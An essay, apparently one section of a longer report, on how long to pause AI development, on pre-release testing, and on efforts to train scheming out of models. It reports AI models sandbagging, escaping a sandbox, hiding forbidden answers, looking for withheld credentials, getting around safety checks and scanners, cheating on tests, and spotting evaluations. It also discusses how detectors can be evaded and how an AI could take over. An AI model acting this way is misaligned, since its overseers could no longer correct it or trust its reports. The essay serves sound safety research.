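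The two models also differ on how long the pause should last. For the pauses Gan compares, the best length is either zero or the full time that rivals allow, which is 12 months in the scenario. Nobody in Gan's model dies of old age during the wait, so if a pause reduces the danger at all, a longer one reduces it more. In Bostrom's model, deaths from old age are the reason the pause ends.

A pause can reduce the total danger and still leave some months unacceptably dangerous. Gan considers a limit of about 5% a month for three leading companies combined. A pause at the start would have to last about 17 months to stay under that limit, five months longer than rivals allow. A company could meet the limit with a 12-month pause if it put all its computing power into safety during the pause, and afterwards whatever it did not need for development. The probability of losing control would fall to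 2%, but customers would get no service for 30 months.

### Objections to Bostrom's approach

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today. This surprised him because Bostrom's earlier work helped establish the idea that the far future matters enormously. When other readers made the same complaint online, Bostrom replied that he would not defend counting only living people as the correct view. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, and that it is useful to work out what each part implies.

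Häggström had anticipated a defence like this. He thinks it allows Bostrom to disown the reckless policies his calculations seem to support, and that Bostrom is still responsible for what he chose to publish first. Bostrom does state the restriction in the paper's title, and he writes that the paper does not, by itself, support any particular policy. But he also compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness, and a reader could easily remember that comparison without the restriction.

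Another objection to the surgery comparison is that a patient can refuse the operation. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should give informed consent before anyone launches superintelligence, and he points out that Bostrom never mentions consent. The equations show which launch date would give people the longest or best lives on average, but not who has the right to take the risk for them.

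Many people might reject an earlier launch even if the calculation is right. They may want their children to outlive them or humanity to continue, and they may not want to live for a thousand years. Bostrom replied that concern for children does favour waiting, but that people also care about their parents, who would benefit from an earlier launch. This reply considers only people alive now, so it does not address the wish for humanity to continue after them.

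Readers also criticised the numbers, starting with the 1,400 years. One thought that Bostrom might as well have chosen a million, and that the model would then favour an immediate launch in all but extreme cases. His basic formula does not support this. With a 50% risk that falls by 5% a year, the best wait is 8.8 years if success brings 1,400 years of life, and 8.2 years if it brings a million. The short waits do depend on AGI extending life a great deal, since the best wait would be about 30 years if it added only 20 years to the average life.

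The speed of safety research matters much more. With a starting risk of 50%, the best wait in the table above is zero, nine years or less than two years, depending on that speed, which nobody has measured. Gan also regards the productivity of safety research as the central unknown, and argues that measuring it would make it easier to promise limits on both risk and delay.

Readers also complained that Bostrom treats medical progress without AGI as a side case and does not estimate how likely it is. If people now in their thirties could live much longer anyway, they would have less reason to gamble on an early launch. Bostrom agreed that better longevity medicine would make the optimal wait longer, but said that progress had been slow. Readers also pointed out that the model includes no outcome worse than death. If a badly aligned AI, or a few people in control of a well-aligned one, could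 trap everyone else in lasting misery, launching early would look worse.

Some readers were most disturbed by how dangerous the "optimal" launch can be. With the same 50% risk falling by 5% a year, the optimal time to launch would be after 8.8 years, when there would still be a 32% chance of killing everyone. Life expectancy at the start would be 774 years. Waiting 40 years would reduce the risk to about 6%, but life expectancy would fall to about 507 years because almost two thirds of the people alive at the start would die before the launch. If waiting did not reduce the risk, launching immediately would be optimal in the model even at a 95% risk, because a 5% chance of living 1,400 years gives an average of 70 years, compared with the 40 that people have now.

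The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that everyone dying in a single day is no worse than the same number of separate deaths. Most people would probably disagree, since separate deaths leave a society and later generations behind.

### Counting future generations

Even a modest concern for later generations lengthens the pause. One reader suggested assuming that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might come after them. In the case above, they would then wait about 22 years instead of 8.8, and the risk at launch would fall from 32% to 16%.

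Someone might instead care only about whether humanity survives. Ordinary deaths then no longer count as a cost of waiting, because new people replace those who die. The remaining cost is the chance that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered disease, destroys humanity before an AGI can help to prevent it. Suppose that this chance is 0.1% a year, which is another invented number. If it replaces the 1% death rate in the simplified example, the best waits become:

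| Speed k (per year) | Counting only people alive now | Counting only humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | none | 42 years |
| 2 | 1.7 years | 2.9 years |
| 12 | 5 months | 8 months |

The choice of standpoint matters most when research is slow, since one standpoint then favors immediate release and the other a wait of four decades. Both favor a fairly short pause when research is fast, because the removable risk is soon gone. People who disagree about the value of future generations could therefore still agree on a pause of several months if they expected rapid early progress.

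People who care about the future can reasonably end the pause before the risk is zero. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the danger of launching a superintelligence against the protection it could give from other existential threats. Binder was surprised that a risk of a few percent could so easily be a rational gamble for humanity, though he considered any such number very speculative. People who cared only about their own survival would accept a higher risk. He therefore warns that spreading better safety techniques may not always make humanity safer.

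## Testing the system before release, and what tests can miss

Real tests are less dependable than the ones in Bostrom's model. A developer can measure what the system can do, see how it behaves in prepared situations, examine its internal computations, and watch it do real work. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both tested unreleased models but found serious faults only after their staff began using them.

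### Measuring what the system can do

In a capability test, testers give the system a task and record whether it succeeds. A system that cannot break into a well-defended computer network, for example, won't do so whatever its goals are. Failure at a dangerous task is therefore reassuring even if nobody trusts the system, as long as it tried its best and had enough time and good tools.

Those conditions are hard to meet. In outside testing, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from general release in April 2026, was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network, a task that would take an expert more than ten hours. It failed in another simulation involving industrial equipment, but according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, its results were still improving when it reached the testers' limit on how much text it could process, so it might have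 succeeded with a higher limit.

A system might also fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a model that worked out all the correct answers to a test and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, though nobody had instructed it to preserve itself.

Cheating causes a different problem, because testers have to decide how to score it. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software, by exploiting bugs in the tests or using methods that the task did not allow. The result depended on how METR counted those attempts:

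| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours | none given |

The usual method, which counts cheating as failure, may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for finding flaws in the test, and excluding attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR considered none of the three numbers robust, and relied on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol could not fully automate AI research. If OpenAI had promised to hold back any model with a horizon above 100 hours, this test could not have shown whether Sol exceeded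 the limit.

METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication. METR wrote that this review did not change its conclusions, but that readers should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Testing how it behaves

To test behaviour, researchers put the system in a situation where it could do something wrong and see whether it does. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) distinguishes fixed tests from adversarial audits. Fixed tests use the same tasks each time, which makes it easy to compare models. In an audit, other AIs search for failures. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI's audits found models that had used other people's credentials, removed checks that stood in their way and fabricated records without telling the user.

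Anthropic's audits work in a similar way. An investigator AI plays the user, simulates the tools the model calls, and adapts to what the model does. Anthropic ran about 2,300 of these investigations on each model it compared.

A system that passes a test behaves well in situations like those tested, provided it behaves the same way outside tests. Tests can still miss rare faults. If a fault appears once in 10,000 conversations, a random sample of 2,300 has only about a 20% chance of including it. Testers would need around 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance. In an audit, the investigator improves the odds by choosing situations where misconduct is more likely, but has to think of those situations first.

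### Looking inside the system

Researchers can read every number inside a running model, but few of them mean anything on their own. One of Anthropic's tools, a sparse autoencoder, separates the activity in part of the model into "features", patterns that tend to appear with a particular idea, such as concealment or a security risk. Another, an activation verbaliser, is a version of the model that Anthropic trained to describe this activity in ordinary language. Researchers can also strengthen or weaken a pattern, which they call steering, and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

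If researchers find nothing suspicious, they have ruled out only the patterns their tools can detect. In one training exercise, Mythos Preview deleted a test file after its own changes had caused the test to fail, and did not report the deletion. The verbaliser's descriptions indicated that the model was thinking about how a grader would score its work, although nothing the model wrote mentioned this. The autoencoder showed no sign of it. Anthropic trusted the verbaliser here and suspected that its autoencoder was too small to have learned the relevant feature. But the verbaliser's descriptions can include false details, so researchers trust ideas more when they recur in those descriptions.

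### Watching it do real work

The developer can also let some of its staff use the system for ordinary work while people and other AIs monitor it. Staff give the system long, untidy tasks that testers find hard to simulate, and it has less reason to think it is being tested. If it behaves well over many sessions, the developer has good evidence that it will behave well in similar work with similar permissions. The developer learns much less about how the system would behave in an emergency or with more power. Because the work is real, the system could also do real damage during the trial.

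### The early versions of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic used all four kinds of examination on Mythos Preview. For the first time, it also delayed widespread internal use of a new model for a 24-hour alignment check. A small group ran about a dozen assessments at once. The group audited the model's behaviour, gave it a week of real requests from Anthropic's coding tools, and tried to get it to steal its own weights.

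The model refused to steal the weights, and the group found no evidence of a coherent hidden goal. But the model did show some warning signs. It was better than its predecessor at completing secret side tasks without a monitor noticing, and it sometimes claimed to have done work it had not done. Research leaders approved it for internal use, which began on 24 February.

Anthropic then observed a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions of the model:

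- A simulated user told the model to escape from a restricted computer and contact the researcher in charge. It did so, but also posted details of its method on public websites, which nobody had requested.
- The model accidentally saw an answer that its instructions told it not to look at. It submitted the answer without admitting this, and widened its margin of error so that the result would look less suspicious.
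- It searched for credentials that staff had deliberately withheld, sometimes after a warning not to work around the obstacle.
- A researcher asked it to stop one evaluation. It stopped similar evaluations for every user, despite specific warnings to be careful.

Anthropic wrote that it had not known how risky these versions were when it first used them. During training, the model had tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes, but the company could not tell what this implied about its behavior in real work.

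The 24-hour check missed the worst behaviour for several reasons. The investigator AI could not convincingly simulate very long sessions, and a small group of testers could not produce the variety of situations that the whole company did. With only a day, the testers also concentrated on the most blatant failures. More time would have helped, but not with the rarest faults. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million coding sessions. Even if the rate were one in a million, testers would need about three million sessions for a 95% chance of seeing a cover-up.

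Inspecting the model's internals helped Anthropic understand what had happened. No worrying features were active when the model ran the search that revealed the forbidden answer, which suggests it found the answer by accident. Features linked to cheating appeared once it had seen the answer, and features linked to strategic manipulation were also active as it chose a less suspicious margin of error. The model had written down some of this reasoning. In other incidents its text was ambiguous, and the internal evidence was the main sign that it recognised it was breaking a rule.

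That evidence did not always make the model's intent clear. In one case, an automatic safety check stopped the model from including a dangerous permission in a script. The model agreed that the check was right, then tried to get around it. Features linked to secrecy and policy violations were active, yet the verbaliser described the workaround as a legitimate way to finish the task. Anthropic thought the model knew it was circumventing a check but may not have considered this wrong.

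When researchers steered an early version of the model by strengthening patterns associated with being peaceful or relaxed, it paused less often to think and took more destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Strengthening patterns associated with frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. A developer who tried to make this model safer by making it calmer might therefore have made it more dangerous.

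Anthropic changed the training several times in response to the incidents and found no clear cover-ups in the final version of Mythos Preview. It judged this version its best-aligned model so far, but also probably the one with the greatest alignment risk. It compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients up more dangerous routes. Staff had given the model more freedom and checked it less often because it was usually reliable. Good results in behaviour tests can therefore increase the harm from the remaining faults, if people respond by supervising the model less.

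### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI had a similar experience with a model that can work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture in geometry. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which OpenAI published in July 2026, describes how the model misbehaved during limited internal use in ways that the company's existing evaluations had not caught.

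The new model often kept trying when it met a restriction, whereas earlier models stopped and returned to the user. In one evaluation, it looked for ways to train a small language model in fewer steps. OpenAI told it to post its results only to the company's internal messaging system, but the public benchmark's instructions were to post them on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the software that restricted its access, and then posted them on GitHub.

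OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-breaking submissions cited it. This leak was harmless because it only helped people train small models faster. If the model had published something dangerous, closing the post would not have undone the damage.

In another incident, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. A scanner detected a credential and blocked the attempt, so the model disguised the credential. It explained this to the user and in its reasoning. A safeguard that judged one action at a time could still miss the problem, because each step might look acceptable by itself.

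OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the incidents into new evaluations. It found that improvements on these evaluations led to safer behaviour in real use. Its models were also worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so OpenAI trained the model to remember them. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole task and can pause the work until the user has looked at it. Finally, OpenAI made it easier for users to see what the model had done.

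OpenAI then replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misconduct than before, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low severity. One miss was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop if it had not timed out. OpenAI restored limited access and several weeks later reported no further serious circumvention.

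This is close to what supporters of a pause before release hope for. People found a fault that earlier tests had missed, and they could stop using the system while they worked on a fix. But OpenAI published no figures for how often the model misbehaved before and after the changes. And the replays tested whether the safeguards would catch known kinds of misconduct, which is easier than catching new kinds.

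Correcting a model's known faults may also remove the warning signs of worse ones. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour in fairly obvious ways. OpenAI shared incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. The visibility of this behaviour reassured METR about OpenAI's ability to notice something more dangerous. METR wrote that it might worry more if future models had far fewer visible faults, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

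Outside testers would need access to the developer's internal systems, as well as the finished model, to see which faults appeared during training and what the company did about them. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes a method for analysing internal incidents and assessing whether training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment.

### Models that recognise tests

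In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AIs for scheming, trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models to reason, before acting, about rules against covert behaviour. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, covert behaviour fell from around 13% to 0.4%. But the models frequently recognised that they were being tested, and the researchers showed that this recognition reduced the rate. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have applied only to tests.

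Later models recognised tests more often but said so less often. IAPS cites results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. It mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%, so someone who judged by the model's own statements would have thought the problem was shrinking.

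Anthropic therefore also looked inside Mythos Preview for signs that it recognised tests. It found evidence that the model privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of the transcripts from its main behaviour tests. The share of individual responses was 7.6%, compared with about 0.3% in a sample of real coding work. When researchers suppressed the related internal patterns in an early version, the model cooperated more with harmful requests, but its deception and attempts to gain power changed little. Recognising tests thus seems to have made this version look somewhat safer than it was, but to have only modestly distorted the results for the behaviours that matter most to a takeover.

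Anthropic's newest figures come from a different measure. A judge model concluded that 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 contained internal evidence linking awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without that information, readers don't know whether the other test results are too favourable or too harsh, or by how much.

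*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a task that tempts a model to take a forbidden shortcut. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of attempts. Adding a sentence that said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour lowered the rate to 7%. The same sentence had little effect on Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. These figures come from a single task, and peralice called the work tentative.

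Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. OpenAI's researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respected warnings and compared the results with the models' behaviour in similar real coding work. Infobae reports that every model did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57% to 84% of test cases, but only 5% to 24% of real ones.

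The models' success depended on which ability they thought the test measured. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they guessed that they should respect the warning, but only 22.8% when they thought they should resist malicious instructions hidden in the material. In the second case, a model may mistake a genuine warning for a trick and ignore it. The researchers cautioned that they had matched test cases to real ones only approximately.

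Test results may err in either direction, so a developer cannot simply add a fixed safety margin to them. It can make the tests more realistic, but OpenAI warned that a test realistic enough for one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Even a simulation that uses real conversations can be recognizable as a test if the simulated tools return inconsistent answers.

Redwood Research suggests measuring how well a model can detect an audit and conceal its intentions. If it can do both, a clean audit is weak evidence of alignment, because a misaligned model would probably have produced the same result. If it is clearly bad at one of them, the developer has more reason to trust the result. However, a model that can hide its intentions may also be able to hide that ability.

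### Before and after the system could take over

Even with better tests, researchers would face the problem Shah raised, that they cannot safely give an AI enough power to take over and see what it does. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that alignment methods therefore have to work the first time, because people may not get a chance to correct a mistake.

Tests can miss problems even when an AI isn't scheming. An honest AI might behave differently once it has options it never had before, or once it is intelligent enough to reconsider its goals. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe. Engineers can test the parts on the ground, but they cannot reproduce every condition of the flight or repair the probe if something breaks after launch.

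Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which Shah co-wrote, makes the more hopeful assumption that general capabilities will not jump suddenly when developers gradually increase inputs such as computing power and research effort. Each new system would then be only somewhat more capable than the last one tested, so researchers could notice when a safety method begins to fail and correct it before moving to a stronger system. Progress might still be very fast in calendar time, particularly if AIs speed up research, so a developer would have to keep its steps small and allow time for testing between them.

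Yudkowsky and Soares could accept that capability grows gradually and still expect a sudden change in behaviour. Suppose an AI wants to take over but will try only if its chance of success is above 50%. Over four generations, that chance rises from 35% to 42%, then 48%, then 53%. The first three generations behave perfectly and the fourth attempts a takeover, although it is only slightly more capable than the third.

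But this example assumes that the AI judges its chances accurately and never reveals its intentions. Real systems might try to take over too early, or show the same tendency when less is at stake. A model that conceals a forbidden answer gives researchers a chance to study concealment long before any model could take over. This argument works only if small acts of misconduct share causes with the large ones that people fear. If they don't, fixing the small ones provides little evidence about whether the large ones will happen.

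The incidents of 2026 give some support to both sides. Mythos Preview tried to get around restrictions in training, which was an early sign of its later misconduct, as one would expect if lessons carry over. Yet Anthropic did not foresee how serious that misconduct would be. OpenAI's earlier models gave up when they met a restriction, while a more persistent one spent an hour getting around it. The change was sharp, but OpenAI could still pause the model and fix the problem because the model was too weak to prevent this.

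Researchers could get better evidence by studying one model, publishing how often they expect the next one to misbehave in realistic situations, and then checking that prediction. If such predictions held for several generations, and repairs developed on weaker models kept working on stronger ones, that would favour Google DeepMind's position. New kinds of misconduct without earlier signs, or repairs that suddenly stopped working, would favour the position of Yudkowsky and Soares.

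Another experiment would vary how likely a model thinks it is to get away with misconduct. If misconduct increased gradually with that chance, researchers would have some basis for estimating what happens when the chance is high. If it stayed near zero and then rose sharply, good behaviour in weaker models would be much less reassuring. The experiment would only work if the model believed the situations were real, and even then the results would come from systems that people could switch off.

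## Provoking failures and trying to repair them

A rare fault is hard to repair because researchers can't easily tell whether a repair has worked. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups by Mythos Preview in fewer than one in a million coding sessions. Even at one in a million, researchers would need about 100 million sessions to collect 100 examples, and another 100 million to test whether a repair had helped. If they trained a copy of the model to cover up its mistakes half the time, they could collect 100 examples in about 200 sessions.

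A hidden fault is harder to repair, because a model that behaves well afterward may only have become better at concealing it. Researchers who create a fault themselves at least know what to look for. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), researchers created several faults to test whether training a model to behave consistently strengthens or weakens them. For one fault, they trained a model on conversations in which the user gave a correct answer and the model confirmed it, then checked whether it would also confirm wrong answers. According to the title, consistency training can make such faults harder to remove.

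### Four kinds of misalignment analogy

The AI 2040 alignment roadmap, a plan for a cautious AI company with a lead of one to twelve months, distinguishes four things that researchers could study to learn about scheming:

| Object of study | How researchers obtain it | How close it is to the feared case | How hard it is to obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural scheming | Use training that a company might really use, and catch a model that schemes | Closest | Hardest, since scheming may not arise and a schemer avoids getting caught |
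| Scheming from a contrived process | Rig the training so that scheming is likely, without training it directly | Real scheming, but perhaps with different causes | Easier, though researchers still have to catch it |
| Trained-in behaviour | Train or instruct a model to act as they think a schemer would | Possibly so different that the results do not transfer | Easy |
| Abstract analogy | Choose a behaviour that is not scheming but has a similar structure | Close only in the chosen respect | Easy, with many varied examples |

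To test a repair on a natural schemer, researchers have to catch it scheming repeatedly. Earlier experiments made this easier by telling the model about its situation, for example that its task conflicted with its goal. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) gave the model no such information. It used training that a leading AI company could plausibly use, but included something that conflicted with the model's goal, such as a business rule favouring certain users. The paper reports that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour, can increase the difference between how a model acts with and without oversight.

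Models have also become misaligned without anyone planning it. According to *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, this has happened just because a model learned to exploit flaws in how its training tasks were scored (reward hacking). One remedy is inoculation prompting, in which trainers tell the model that exploiting the flaw is acceptable in that task. This makes the model less likely to learn to break rules in general.

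Researchers can make scheming more common and easier to catch by using a contrived process. But each adjustment makes the result less like scheming that would arise by accident.

Trained-in behaviour has the opposite problem from natural scheming, because it may be too easy to detect and remove. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* notes that simple detectors that read a model's internal activity can catch models trained to misbehave in response to a trigger. Ordinary further training has removed the triggers from small models. Real scheming might be just as easy to remove, or these artificial faults might be "shallow" in a way that real ones are not.

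Redwood therefore suggests practising on deeply ingrained habits, even harmless ones. In one project, researchers would take a model that already reward-hacks, train it not to do so in a few cases, and check whether it stopped in general or only in similar cases. A developer might face the same question after catching an AI in several suspicious acts that did not prove it was scheming.

Another project would train a model to give dangerous information it normally refuses to give, without showing it any correct answers. This resembles the problem of getting full effort from an AI that deliberately underperforms, since the trainers cannot supply the answer the model is withholding.

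The roadmap's low-confidence guess is that about half the value of these approaches would come from models that really scheme (including those produced by rigged training), a third from abstract analogies, and a sixth from trained-in behaviour, which is the easiest fault to create.

### An attempt to train a fault away

In *Political sycophancy as a model organism of scheming* (2025), Alex Mallen and Vivek Hebbar tried to repair a failure that is, in the roadmap's terms, an abstract analogy to scheming. Their model expressed conservative political views only when it was confident that the user was conservative, just as a schemer would try to take power only when it was confident of getting away with it.

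Researchers started with Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, and trained it on 300 political questions, each with two possible answers. They also gave it private instructions to hide its conservative views from anyone who might not share them. It then gave conservative answers to conservative users and liberal answers to liberal users more than 99% of the time.

Next they trained it to give liberal answers to conservative users, as a developer might train an AI that had fallen into a trap. In a harder version, the examples came only from people who mentioned liking guns, many of whom could have been liberals. The model gave liberal answers to openly conservative users 85% of the time after 16 examples and 99% of the time after 800.

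The model had therefore learned more than how to avoid one kind of trap. But it also began to describe many conservative users as liberal, so it may have partly stopped recognising the situation in which it used to misbehave. A schemer that changed in the same way would still want power but would now suspect that every opportunity was a trap. It would behave well until it found an opportunity it was sure was real. Mallen and Hebbar were not very confident in their measure of what the model believed.

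They also tried ordinary training on 2,400 questions from liberal users, whom the model already answered as intended. The effect depended on the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model's weights. At the lowest rate, the unwanted answers fell by 5 percentage points. At the highest, they fell by 88.5 points in this model but by only 57.7 points in another built the same way from a different random starting point. A developer who tested a repair on only one of these models could easily have misjudged it.

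Gemma has only 4 billion weights and was choosing between two answers, and larger models may be harder to repair. In the *Sleeper Agents* experiments of 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave when a trigger appeared, and some kept misbehaving after several kinds of safety training. Their models with fewer than 52 billion weights did not resist reinforcement learning, so the encouraging result with Gemma may not apply to models anywhere near the size of an AGI.

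### Catching misalignment and trying again

Developers also need a way to find and repair faults that they did not create. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, by the alignment researcher Sam Bowman, proposes one for early AGIs that are about as capable as human experts. The name comes from the barriers that keep a child's bowling ball out of the gutter. The developer expects some attempts at alignment to go wrong, and sets up several largely independent ways to notice. The plan has seven steps:

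1. The developer starts with a pretrained model, which has learned from a large body of text but has no training as an assistant.
2. It trains the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, using existing methods.
3. At several points during this training, staff look for misalignment in many ways at once. They might inspect the model's internals, for example, or use prompts that take it out of its usual role as an assistant.
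4. If they find a warning sign, they quickly look for an approximate cause. They can read training logs, compare versions saved at different times and run small experiments.
5. They return to a version from before the problem, change the training and try again.
6. They repeat this until they see no more warning signs. If they keep failing in the same way, they change plans and try to explain why alignment looks intractable.
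7. They begin using the model widely, inside and outside the company, while continuing to monitor it. A serious warning sign sends them back to looking for a cause.

Anthropic had already done something like this with Claude 3.7, an older model. It tested partly trained versions, found reward hacking in programming tasks, and changed the training to reduce it. Some remained, and users still found that the released model took frustrating shortcuts.

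Bowman's argument has four premises:

- If an early AGI is misaligned enough to cause irreversible harm, some known technique could probably reveal this in time.
- Ordinary training could plausibly produce a misaligned AGI, so developers need to check.
- Existing training methods can also produce an aligned one, at least under good conditions.
- Researchers are unlikely to understand alignment well enough in the next few years to predict which attempts will succeed.

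If all four are true, trial and error should find an aligned model after a reasonably small number of attempts. Bowman accepts that this means giving up on proving with high confidence that the model is safe. He thinks a developer with limited time would still gain more confidence from building detectors than from trying to develop a complete theory.

The premise about detection is the most important. Bowman argues that a misaligned model would have great difficulty evading half a dozen well-built detectors at once. It would have to plan harm without showing any sign of it in its written reasoning or in the internal patterns that researchers can read. It would also have to tell real opportunities to cause harm from many artificial ones, while people checked samples of its work.

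But much depends on whether the detectors fail independently. Suppose there are six, and each catches half of all misaligned models. If their failures are independent, 1 misaligned model in 64, or 1.6%, evades all six. If a tenth of misaligned models have some ability that defeats every detector, such as reliably recognising tests, about 11% evade all six. Adding more detectors with the same weakness would hardly help.

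Bowman wrote that researchers had seen essentially no naturally occurring misalignment that thorough testing before deployment clearly could not have caught. This is less reassuring after the incidents of 2026, in which Anthropic's 24-hour check missed the worst behaviour of Mythos Preview and an internal tool missed signs that another tool found. However, a one-day check is not thorough testing, and monitoring during internal use caught the behaviour in time for Anthropic to change the training. Bowman's plan includes such monitoring because he expects some faults to get through the earlier checks.

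He also acknowledges several other problems:

- A warning may be ambiguous, since a harmful act can look much like an honest mistake. Developers then have to judge whether to investigate, and competition may influence that judgement.
- Each new attempt may mean discarding an expensive part of the training, so the plan works only if rivals and regulators leave the developer enough time.
- A system well above human level might find ways past the detectors that no human tester had imagined. Existing training methods may also stop working on such a system.

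Some warnings should make the developer doubt the detectors. Staff might catch a model misbehaving in a trap while checks of its internals show nothing wrong, or find it reasoning about how to get past their tests. A model might also wait, before misbehaving, for evidence that testers cannot fake, such as the factors of a huge number that nobody can yet factor. In these cases, retraining until the warnings stop would not be enough.

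Researchers can use deliberately misaligned models to look for such weaknesses in advance. In Bowman's version, a team that knows every detector builds a misaligned model designed to evade them all and then take a harmful action in a simulation. If the team succeeds, the detectors need more work, but its failure would be weaker evidence of safety because it did not try many other kinds of misaligned model.

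### How retraining can weaken the tests

Each time a developer rejects one model and tries another, it favours models that pass the tests, either because they are aligned or because the tests miss their faults. A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much this matters.

Suppose 20% of training attempts produce a misaligned model, and the tests catch 90% of those without rejecting any aligned ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, 800 aligned and 20 misaligned models pass, so 2.4% of the models that pass are misaligned. If 80% of attempts produce a misaligned model, 200 aligned and 80 misaligned models pass, so 29% of those that pass are misaligned.

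The repairs may also teach models to pass the tests without making them aligned. If the catch rate falls to 50%, the results are much worse:

| Attempts that produce a misaligned model | Misaligned models caught | Models that pass but are misaligned | Average attempts until one passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 2.4% | 1.2 |
| 80% | 90% | 29% | 3.6 |
| 20% | 50% | 11% | 1.1 |
| 80% | 50% | 67% | 1.7 |

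If the tests get worse at finding failures, a model will pass them sooner, and a developer short of time might take this as a sign that its repairs are working.

Matt MacDermott argues in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025) that developers should save their tests for the end of training. He imagines a set of training ideas, only 10% of which produce an aligned model, and a test that gives the right result 90% of the time for both aligned and misaligned models. If the developer tries random ideas and discards every model that fails, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead trains the model to pass the test, the chance probably stays near 10%, because MacDermott assumes that a misaligned model needs only a small change to pass.

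Bowman's method falls between these cases. His staff do not train the model directly on the detectors, but they use a detector's warning to decide what to change. More attempts will produce aligned models if the staff find and remove the underlying cause, but changing only whatever set off the detector mostly teaches the next model to avoid setting it off.

*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, argues that training on a test can be worthwhile if it makes the model more likely to be aligned. For example, a test that a powerful model could easily fake might still be useful to train on early, when the model is too weak to fake it and its values can still change. But the gain has to be large. In the invented example, if training on the test reduces the catch rate from 90% to 50%, it must also cut the share of misaligned attempts from 20% to just under 5%,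 or the final risk increases.

The same reply points out that training attempts are not independent, because the same people design them, often with small variations on one method. Each failure is therefore evidence that the method is bad or that alignment is hard. Suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that 20% or 80% of its attempts produce a misaligned model. If its tests catch 90% of misaligned models, a model that passes on the first attempt has a 9% chance of being misaligned. If two models have already failed, the chance for a third that passes is about 25%, unless the developer has good reason to think its repairs worked.

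Bowman thinks a developer with excellent versions of all his detectors could plausibly repeat the process thousands of times without weakening them much. With only two or three detectors and bad luck, a handful of repetitions might produce a dangerous model that passes. He suggests adding new detectors late in the process if many attempts fail. Developers could also measure this weakening by training a deliberately faulty model against one detector and checking how much worse the others become at finding the fault.

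The roadmap leaves open whether to train against clear cases of scheming at all. Such training could make an AI less likely to get caught and teach it about the developer's safeguards. According to the roadmap, the case for training is stronger when the developer has many different detectors or is in such a hurry that it will use the model anyway.

### Whether a repair works on the real system

A repair that works on a weak model may fail on an AGI. *Why "training against scheming" is hard* describes several ways this could happen. Training may reduce scheming in tests but not in real use, because the training examples were too narrow. Other pressures on the model may gradually undo the repair. The model may also find loopholes in how the trainers reward it, or pretend to have changed.

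In *Iterated Development and Study of Schemers (IDSS)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research proposes working up to the AGI gradually. Researchers would begin with AIs barely capable of scheming, which take few resources to study and are easy to catch. They would design the training to produce many different schemers and use these to improve their detectors. As the detectors got better, they could make the schemers more realistic. They would then apply what they had learned to slightly stronger AIs, make corrections, and repeat this until they reached the strongest system.

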